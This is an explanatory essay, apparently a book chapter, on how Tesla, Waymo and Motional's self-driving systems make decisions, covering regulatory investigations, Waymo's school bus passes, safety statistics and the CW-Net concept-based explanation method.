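People at Tesla choose which drivers the car copies. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, staff graded clips of human driving, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. When someone in the February audience asked whether the simulator gives rewards or penalties, for example for collisions, Elluswamy said it does, using either a model or explicit collision checks. So training goes beyond copying, and people write some of the values by hand. Elluswamy didn't say how large the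 penalties are, or whether hitting a cyclist is penalized more than scraping a bumper.

### Stop signs

US traffic law requires drivers to stop completely at a stop sign, but Isaacson's book reports that about 95 per cent of them creep through.

Tesla programmed rolling stops into a test version of FSD in 2020. The car could roll through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph if the speed limit on all the roads was 30 mph or less, visibility was good and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The rule saved the people in the car a few seconds but exposed anyone the cameras had missed to a small risk. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled the software in almost 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a wireless update. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

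This was an easy case for engineers. They could see from the conditions in the code when the car would roll and why, and they could switch the feature off without retraining anything.

With imitation learning, a car can start rolling through stop signs again without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose 95 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign at 5 mph and the other five stop. A network trained to minimise squared error will learn the average speed, 4.75 mph, and its engineers will have no threshold to delete. They could train it only on the five drivers who stopped. But those drivers may have stopped because another car was crossing, and the network might learn to stop for crossing cars and ignore the sign, another case of causal confusion.

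If Tesla teaches its cars to stop fully at stop signs, it is teaching them to follow the law instead of copying most drivers. It might still be teaching them what people value, since many drivers who roll through stop signs would probably say that everyone should stop.

Some failures at stop signs can't be attributed to human habits. A Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's own data confirm driver assistance was on, though the system may have been Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, rather than FSD.

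### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD in the same month as Elluswamy's talk. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) covers about 2.88 million cars and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had driven into a junction against a red light. Other reports describe cars that entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, or crossed a double yellow line while going straight. Going around the puddle also means using the opposing lane, so the network has to learn when people accept that.

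Few drivers would defend running a red light, so these incidents are poor evidence that FSD copies human values, but they don't show that it learned bad ones either. The car may have misread the light, or it may have read the light correctly and given it too little weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to the car, because its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it made a mistake or had a bad priority. At least some of the cars had apparently stopped at the red light before driving on. FSD could conceivably have learned this from American drivers, who often do it legally to turn right, but only Tesla can test that guess.

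NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, requests evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations. It cites 62 complaints and requires a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to list how the system classified the signals and road markings, whether that was accurate, and what manoeuvre the system planned. It also has to give its own assessment of the causes and failure mechanisms. In the Tempe crash, Uber's modules had routinely produced such a timeline. With an end-to-end model, engineers can report what the system perceived only from the auxiliary outputs, and even a complete timeline may not show why the system decided to go after correctly detecting a red light.

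Several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault was repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. When a fault is repeatable, engineers can test a fix against it. NHTSA does not say whether Tesla corrected a map entry for Joppa or changed how the network handles red lights everywhere. In the June talk, Elluswamy described the danger of a "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one thing breaks another. He hopes to avoid it by training one large model on all the data at once and testing it thoroughly before release.

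The investigation was still open in June 2026, when the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, raised it with European governments. According to Electrek, NHTSA had upgraded a separate investigation in March. It covers nine crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Visibility matters for the puddle too, because going around it is safe only if the car can detect when its view is too poor.

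### Two cars that stopped on the freeway

In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in moving freeway traffic, and both drivers died when other vehicles hit their cars from behind. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes what is publicly known. On 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9.25 pm, and a truck knocked it into a second truck. On 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am, and a pickup hit it.

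Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that driver assistance was on and each car was at 0 mph. It blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and the field for where the system is meant to operate, calling them confidential business information. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson identified further deaths and again asked how much the public can learn from redacted records.

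Stopping in a live lane shifts risk onto the car's occupants and the people behind. The car might have stopped because the software reacted to a hazard that wasn't there, as Uber's sometimes did, because a hand-written routine took over after the driver ignored warnings, or because the driver braked. Each cause would need a different correction, and readers can't tell from the public versions of the reports which one happened.

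Burrell attributed this kind of opacity to secrecy, and Tesla could end it by removing the redactions. NHTSA probably knows more than the public, since a company that claims confidentiality in an investigation must also give the agency a complete version. Tesla's engineers should know even more, because they have the software and whatever data the cars saved. If a hand-written routine stopped the cars, the engineers can probably establish that as firmly as Exponent established the cause of Cruise's pull-over. If the network stopped them, the engineers can replay the scene, change parts of it and check the auxiliary outputs, but they may still have only a well-tested guess. The redactions therefore don't show that Tesla's engineers don't understand their car, but they do prevent anyone else from checking.

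### The Dutch approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) explains that drivers in the Netherlands may take their hands off the wheel but must stay attentive and remain fully responsible. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 18 months of assessment and testing. It concludes that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance because FSD monitors the driver continuously and strictly.

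That conclusion depends heavily on the person in the driver's seat, so RDW could reach it without anyone being able to predict what the network will do at the next puddle. Uber relied on its operator in the same way in Tempe. By September, a US congressman was asking NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

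Outsiders can't check RDW's reasoning because it sealed its safety review as a commercial secret at Tesla's request. ETSC complained in June that no public evidence supported the claim that FSD makes roads safer. Reuters later obtained emails showing that Tesla had pressed RDW to scale back the review and had objected to a €365,000 bill (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). RDW denies that Tesla gave it misleading data. RDW may have resisted the pressure, but outsiders can't confirm that while the review is sealed.

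Other countries can accept the Dutch approval individually, and ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026) lists Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania as having done so by 12 June. EU-wide approval needs a majority in a committee of member states, which meets in private. On 6 October the committee set aside only 25 minutes for the subject and held no vote (Loupia, *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*, 2026). Germany's transport minister has since backed a fast approval (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026), and Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The committee may vote on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

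Publishing the file would let critics examine RDW's tests and results. They probably wouldn't learn how the network weighs a passenger's comfort against an oncoming driver's safety, because a network trained on examples has no entry for that tradeoff that could be copied into a file.

People did write down at least one of the system's trade-offs. The European version could exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, and ETSC objected that this could help drivers to speed. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the margin to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 km/h, that lowers the car's top speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h.

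## Waymo: a strong safety record and the school buses it passed

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes much more crash data than Tesla, and the data look very good. They are the best evidence for the view that if a car has been shown to drive more safely than people do, nobody, including its engineers, needs to know why it does what it does.

People who hold this view often compare cars with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that proving a medical AI is accurate should matter more than explaining how it works. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compared driverless cars to a medical trial in the New York Times. Researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical,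 and the surgeon thinks the cars' results justify expanding their use just as quickly.

Schneier also quotes a co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who objects that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. But a drug trial compares deaths among people who get the drug with deaths among those who don't. The equivalent for self-driving cars is a comparison with human drivers, which Waymo publishes.

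### The crash record

The latest analysis from Waymo (2026) covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver, through March 2026. The company gives the reductions as percentages, and Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, adds the number of crashes avoided. The other figures in the table are approximate and are calculated from those two.

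| Crashes with | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Rate per million miles, Waymo and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 45 | 3 | 48 | 0.01 and 0.22 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | 67 | 373 | 0.3 and 1.7 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | 155 | 862 | 0.7 and 3.9 |

Waymo also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and roughly 85 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

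Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same cities, adjusted for unreported crashes and for the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. Every crash counts regardless of fault, even when a human driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo. This rule is sensible because the company doesn't get to decide who was to blame.

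Three serious crashes are very few to base a percentage on. A standard 95 per cent interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 48 crashes expected of human drivers, that implies a true reduction of between 82 and 99 per cent, and even 82 per cent would be remarkable. This range treats the human figure as exact, but it is an estimate.

The evidence on deaths alone is thinner. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. If people cause p deaths per mile, a fleet that is no better has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of driving n miles without a death. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

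n ≈ 3 / p

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show only that it was no worse than people. One death would increase the distance required. "Driving to Safety", whose abstract Schneier reprints, concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". That conclusion concerned proof before launch. Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week, so its total has probably passed 275 million since March, but it gathered this evidence with the public already on the road.

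Critics dispute how much the comparison proves. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The benchmark is also fairly easy to beat, since average human driving includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and old cars with poor brakes. A sober professional in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's own staff do the analysis, although outsiders can download the data and repeat it. Waymo's true advantage could be smaller than reported, but only a very large error would erase it.

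### Safety cases and approval rules

Regulators increasingly want a safety case as well as a good safety record. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers start with one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until they can support each with a test, an analysis or field data. The nuclear and rail industries used safety cases long before the car industry did.

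For school buses, the claim might be that the car stops for a bus with flashing red lights and stays stopped until the lights go off. That depends on smaller claims: the cameras detect the bus from every angle, the software recognises the lights in bright sun, the planner keeps the car still, and no other rule overrides the planner. Suppose the evidence for the last claim is 10,000 simulated stops. A good reviewer will ask whether any of the simulations included a second bus waiting behind the first, and whether the engineers reran them after the latest software release.

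Waymo described its approach in a 2023 white paper. Its main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which it supports with hazard analyses, simulation, on-road monitoring and crash rates. An engineer can support much of a safety case without knowing why a network behaves as it does, because repeated tests of its behaviour count as evidence. But without some knowledge of how the parts interact, it is hard to support a claim that no other rule will override the planner.

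The United Nations forum for vehicle rules has drafted a global regulation on automated driving that relies on this method. Manufacturers would have to show an audited safety management system, a safety case, results from track and road tests, and a plan for monitoring cars in use and reporting serious incidents. The car should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The forum's working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. UN Regulation No. 157 already covers automated lane keeping on motorways.

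Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and making roads safer overall. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and inspectors can investigate incidents without having to assign blame. The government plans to implement the full system in the second half of 2027, with permits for small commercial pilots before then.

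Neither set of rules requires a manufacturer to explain every choice its network makes. Unlike either, German law forbids certain reasons for a choice, such as a person's age. The public also gains little from a safety case it can't read, as with the Dutch review of Tesla's system. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before they sell or operate them. NHTSA steps in when it suspects a defect.

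### A bus in Atlanta

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm. When the lights are flashing and the sign is extended, drivers behind the bus must stop, and on most roads so must oncoming drivers, because children may be crossing. Stopping delays everyone on the road a little, but driving past the bus puts the children at risk.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop sign on the other side of the bus. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

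Cameras on the buses of Austin's school district (Austin ISD) had already recorded some of these passes. In its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car passed the bus moments after a student had walked in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

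NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed for its recall, describes a cause that the company's engineers found in October. The software had long included a courtesy rule that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles such as public and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classed a Waymo waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the courtesy rule then made the car drive past the flashing lights.

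Giving way to a bus is good driving, and the new prediction method was presumably good too, since Waymo chose to release it, but combining them was dangerous. Uber's and Cruise's rules failed in much the same way. The recall report does not explain why the new method made that mistake about the car's position, and the method is the part that engineers are most likely to have trained rather than written.

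### The passes after the fix

Waymo installed new software in all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. On 5 November, the company told the Austin district in a letter that updates were in place. The district counted five more passes after that letter and concluded that the updates weren't working. That conclusion was understandable but premature, because FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 filmed passes to 14 November, when some cars may still have had the old software.

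The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road on school mornings and afternoons. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA on 24 November, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so. It hadn't. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced a recall on 5 December, it said it believed the fixes were sufficient and that it would keep operating. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

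According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district had counted 24 passes by mid-January, five more in five or six weeks of school. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been eight or nine more. Even if the update had done nothing, there would have been five or fewer about one time in seven by chance, so the lower number was weak evidence that the update had helped.

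At least one of the later passes had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened in Austin at about 7.55 am on 12 January. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. The software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who answered no. The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

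The November update could not have prevented this, because the software had kept the car still until a person gave the wrong answer. Engineers could change how much weight the software gives that answer, or forbid the car to pass while its cameras detect an extended stop arm. But some cars would then get stuck behind broken-down buses whose lights are still flashing.

The courtesy rule may not have been the only cause. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the rule, but the district filmed 19 passes over roughly the same months. Some of the other seven may not have led to a citation. In February, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company was evaluating each incident and working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns (The Verge, 2026). Waymo would probably not need that data if the courtesy rule explained every pass.

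Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). The board has not yet named a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 at the earliest.

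On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. If the count runs up to this autumn, it includes nearly three times as many school weeks after the fix as between the August release and the fix, so most of the illegal passes would come after the fix even if the update had halved their rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA may still decide that the company needs a new or wider recall.

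None of the passes at school buses led to a collision, as far as the published documents show. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

### How the engineers did

Waymo's engineers failed to predict that their cars would pass the school buses. They released a new prediction method without finding out how it would interact with an existing rule. Wendy Ju, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, told The Verge that it is hard to know what to design around without some understanding of everything that might happen. That difficulty could explain a failure with something rare, such as an inflatable dinosaur in the road, but school buses are common on American streets, and the law specifies exactly how drivers must respond to them. A test with a waiting car and a bus with its lights flashing could have revealed the fault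 before the release, if it included whatever made the software classify the car as an obstruction.

They did better at explaining the passes afterwards. Within about five weeks of the first case it knew of, Waymo had traced the behaviour to a particular release and rule. The explanation is specific enough that engineers could test it by replaying a recorded stop with the courtesy rule switched off and checking that the car stays where it is. Waymo has not published such a replay, though it validated the update before releasing it. The explanation is probably right for the passes it covers, but some remain unexplained.

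Waymo's efforts to correct the problem have partly failed so far. The engineers could change the order of two rules within days. They then told a school district that the problem was being solved, but cars kept passing the district's buses for at least four more months. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman complains that Waymo twice promised a fix. Later changes may have worked if Waymo's statement about citations is complete, but passes that no camera filmed don't produce citations.

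### Why the crash rate hardly registers a school bus

Waymo was publishing excellent safety figures throughout these months, and the figures were probably right. A short calculation shows how both things can be true. Suppose the Austin passes had continued at 1.5 a week for a 36-week school year, which makes 54. In a full year at two million miles a week, the fleet drives 104 million miles. At the rates in the table, Waymo's cars would have about 73 injury crashes over that distance and human drivers about 408:

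1 − 73 / 408 = 82 per cent fewer

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that one illegal pass in ten injured a child. That would add about five crashes:

1 − 78 / 408 = 81 per cent fewer

Five children injured at bus stops in one city would cause a public outcry, but would lower Waymo's headline figure by only one percentage point. At a more realistic risk of one injury for every thousand times a car passes a school bus, the change would be far too small to notice.

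The average mostly reflects what cars do most, such as following traffic and waiting at lights. To judge how a car treats school buses, engineers need to divide the number of illegal passes by the number of times a car met a stopped bus. Nineteen passes in 1,000 encounters would be dreadful, but 19 in 100,000 would be far better than many human drivers manage. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but the public documents don't give it. Without it, the public can't check Peña's statement, in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), that Waymo is safer around school buses than human drivers.

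The number of passes found depends on who is checking for them. Los Angeles's school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents. Koopman suspects that the known cases are a small fraction of the total, because many districts have no cameras on their buses.

School buses are one rare situation among many. In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). Another 2026 recall covered cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. These faults would be hard to find in a crash rate averaged over 220 million miles. "Proven behaviour" is therefore a good reason to let the cars on the road, but it covers only the situations that come up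 often enough to measure. For the others, engineers have to work out in advance what the car will do, which takes some understanding of how it decides.

### Is it a double standard?

In its request to Waymo, NHTSA requires the company to explain the decision-making that led to each potential violation. Where video leaves the behaviour "not fully interpretable", Waymo must also supply further views of what the software perceived and planned. The five human drivers who passed the same bus in Austin in January will get a ticket at most, and nobody will ask them for a comparable explanation.

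In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argue that such demands often hold machines to an unfairly high standard. Like Pierre Baldi, they begin with how opaque people are. A driver who passes a bus may say, "I thought it had finished loading", and others accept this as an explanation although it describes nothing that happened in the driver's brain. Psychologists have also found that people often invent their reasons afterwards without realising it. Zerilli and colleagues still think algorithms should explain their decisions, but in terms of goals and beliefs, as people do with one another. They -think that people who insist on seeing an algorithm's inner workings are asking for more than any human can provide.

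Waymo did well by that standard. Any driver can understand the explanation that the car was trying to get out of the bus's way, and it is better supported than the explanations most drivers give.

In a 2022 reply, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in at least some situations, and they discuss automated transport as one place where it matters. People can explain their decisions to each other in terms of goals and beliefs because their minds are alike, so a listener can fill in the rest. An algorithm may reach its decision in a way no person would. An explanation in everyday terms can then leave out what went wrong, and people need to know how the system was designed to work and where it departed from that design.

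The school bus incidents support Günther and Kasirzadeh's view. The everyday explanation is true, but an engineer who knew only that would not know that a change to the prediction method had triggered the passes, or where else the change might cause trouble. A $300 ticket also gives a human driver a reason to be more careful, whatever the driver was thinking. It has no effect on a neural network, so engineers must find the cause and change it.

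That argument applies to failures, especially repeated ones. It does much less to justify keeping a car off the road because nobody can explain how it merges smoothly into traffic. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, more people would be injured while a city waited for full explanations.

### How much of the driver is one network?

How well engineers can explain the next failure depends partly on how Waymo builds its software, which outsiders know only in outline. Waymo's researchers published an end-to-end model called EMMA in 2024. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, the journalist Junko Yoshida asked whether the company had begun using EMMA in its cars. A spokesperson answered that "pure E2E models aren't enough" to guarantee safety at scale. Waymo said it combines the efficiency of end-to-end learning with a detailed representation of the scene and rigorous evaluation.

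In December 2025, Waymo described one large model whose parts it trains together, as in an end-to-end system, but which also produces readable descriptions of objects and roads along the way. A separate layer in the car checks the planned trajectory before the car follows it. In the categories Guan and colleagues use, this would count as end-to-end with inspectable parts. The recall report is consistent with this, since it describes a prediction method and a courtesy rule that engineers could discuss separately.

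Koopman told Yoshida that he had heard only speculation about Waymo switching to end-to-end learning, but thought it would happen eventually. He calls the approach seductive because it gets a company through the first 90 per cent of the work quickly, with fewer programmers and no one to label objects, but he also considers it dangerous. A Waymo that drove end to end would be "a completely different vehicle", he says, and the company could not simply carry over the old car's safety data. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the record alone, because the 220 million miles already come from many software releases, and a new architecture would change far more than the August 2025 release, which unintentionally altered how the cars behaved at school buses.

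Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, pointed to a "rash of video" of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic. She said this had never happened before and guessed that end-to-end learning was the cause. She offered no evidence beyond the timing, and an ordinary software change could have had the same effect, as the one in August did. Her complaint that companies test too little is easier to support. She wants companies to be able to back claims about what their cars can do with test results, and in November 2025 Waymo could not have produced convincing ones for school buses.

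According to Yoshida, the car parts supplier Bosch keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning even when it trains them together, but its technology chief had no clear answer when an audience member asked how readable the connections between the blocks are. Koopman thinks engineers need some structure in the middle of the network that lets them "wiretap" what passes through it.

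## Motional's concept network: reading a planner from the inside

The robotaxi company Motional and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have built something close to the wiretap that Koopman wants. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, makes a learned planner pass its information through a set of named scores, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A person in the car can read the scores on a screen. Unlike PilotNet's saliency maps, these scores are supposed to explain the planner's decisions in words.

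Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) first described the method in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the study on 2 September 2026. They tested the method on an early, experimental Motional planner. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer on the team, admits in the post *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that this planner had "notable gaps". Those gaps made it a good subject, because explaining a faultless planner would have revealed little.

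### From rewards to concepts

Separate perception software detects the objects around the car, and the planner is a neural network that works in four steps:

1. A part called the scene encoder turns the information about the road and traffic into a compact list of numbers.
2. The planner considers many candidate trajectories in that scene.
3. A reward layer gives each candidate a single number, its reward.
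4. The car follows the candidate with the highest reward.

In simplified notation, the reward of a trajectory is

reward(τ) = R(E(s, τ))

where s is the scene, τ the trajectory, E the encoder and R the reward layer. An engineer can print the rewards and find that stopping scored 3.4 and driving on scored 3.1. That shows which option won but not why, because the numbers that E passes to R have no names.

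CW-Net keeps the encoder and replaces the reward layer with two new parts. A concept classifier, C, converts the encoder's numbers into a score for each named concept. A new reward layer, R′, then computes the reward from those scores alone:

reward(τ) = R′(C(E(s, τ)))

The team trained the classifier on 130 million scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They trained the whole system to make the same choices as the original planner, so the car would drive as before.

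To see what engineers could do with such scores, suppose the planner is comparing two trajectories, and R′ multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

| Concept | Weight | Score if the car drives on | Score if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Close to another vehicle | −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Close to cyclist | −5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Making progress | +2 | 1 | 0 |
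| Reward | | −1.7 | −1.3 |

The car stops. If an engineer lowers the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and repeats the sum, the total for driving on becomes 0.7 and the car keeps going, so that concept caused the stop. "Close to another vehicle" has the highest score on the trajectory the car chose, but it didn't affect the choice because it scored just as high on the other trajectory. A screen that showed only the chosen trajectory's scores would mislead the driver about why the car stopped. An engineer with the full log could avoid the mistake by comparing the two columns.

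The team also built a parallel version, which keeps the original reward layer and runs the classifier beside it. The scores in that version show what information the encoder contains, but they don't affect how the car drives. Tesla's auxiliary outputs have the same weakness.

### Three stops on a test track

Motional installed CW-Net in a robotaxi and drove it on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. Kenny and colleagues report three situations in which the car stopped and the driver had to work out why.

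In the first test, the car stopped unexpectedly near some parked vehicles. This test used the parallel version, so the concept scores could not have caused the stop. They could still help the driver guess when the car would stop again, but of the three tests, this one gives the weakest evidence that the explanation is faithful.

In the second test, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The screen showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was none. When the researchers took the cone away, the car stopped anyway. Tomov attributes the stop to the planner "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. Removing the cone was a counterfactual test of the driver's theory, and the result refuted it. The test didn't establish Tomov's explanation, because something else might have both raised the score and made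 the car stop. To check that, an engineer could set the score to zero in a replay and see whether the planner drives on.

In the third test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the driver reasonably assumed that it was stopping for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the learned planner's trajectory would have hit the cyclist, and that hand-written fallback rules overrode it and stopped the car.

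Accounts of the cause differ slightly. MIT News writes that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* is more precise, reporting that the perception system had detected the cyclist but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists.

### A good stop for a bad reason

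The cyclist test is the most important of the three because the car stopped as a good driver would have. The other two stops were puzzling, so someone would have investigated them anyway, but a tester counting collisions would have recorded this one as a success each time. By protecting the cyclist, the fallback rules also hid the evidence that the planner was dangerous.

Engineers rely on two layers of protection, and the test shows how they can lose one without noticing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working planner fails to avoid a cyclist once in 1,000 encounters and the fallback rules also fail once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the car hits a cyclist once in a million encounters. If the planner has no information about cyclists and heads for them every time, the car hits one once in 1,000 encounters. A team would need thousands of encounters to discover the difference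 from collisions alone. Emergency braking also starts late, which leaves less margin on a wet road and gives the driver behind less warning.

Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware ... Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, tried to account for this problem with a "Joint F1" score, which gives credit only when both the action and the stated reason are correct. They list 33 acceptable pairs, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The stop for the cyclist would fail on this score if the car's stated reason reflected what the planner had done. But their network chooses the action first and then feeds that choice into the part that produces the reason, so the reason can match the human label without having influenced the action. CW-Net's main version computes the concept scores before it makes the choice.

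It is less clear how much CW-Net contributed to the diagnosis. The low cyclist score made the driver suspicious, but further analysis was needed to show that the fallback rules were braking the car. Engineers could have found that without any concepts by comparing the planned trajectory with what the car did, or by checking which inputs the planner received, since someone at Motional had presumably configured them. The display did give the driver a reason to look into the braking. Without it, the driver would have trusted the car more after every stop.

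### What people learned from the concepts

The preprint reports an online study with 120 participants, whose mean ratings differed (3.37 versus 5.46) depending on whether they had seen the explanations. The Nature version has different studies. According to The Rundown, one involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The second study included 99 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks. People who saw the concepts were better at predicting what the car would do, including during surprising events.

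The comparison with speed and steering is useful because any extra information might help people predict a car's behaviour. But the study's public-road recordings came from Las Vegas, with a person driving. Participants watched a screen with nothing else to do, and the study doesn't show whether a safety driver could read a score, understand it and brake in time. According to The Rundown, the project page acknowledges that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. The page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner.

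These studies also concern drivers and passengers more than engineers. A driver who learns that the car detects stopped vehicles that aren't there can take over sooner, but an engineer has to find and remove the fault, and predicting the car's behavior correctly is only the first step toward that.

### Does "cyclist" mean cyclist?

In the preprint, the concept classifier has an average recall (the share of real cases it finds) of 77 per cent. Its average precision (the share of its positive results that are correct) is 23 per cent, so it is wrong about three times in four when it reports a concept.

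If the concept is rare, the classifier's scores may still follow it fairly well. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scenes contain a stopped vehicle ahead. A classifier with these averages would flag about 335 scenes, 77 correctly and 258 wrongly. The wrong flags would cover only 2.6 per cent of the 9,900 scenes without such a vehicle. Even so, a driver who saw the label light up would usually find no stopped vehicle ahead.

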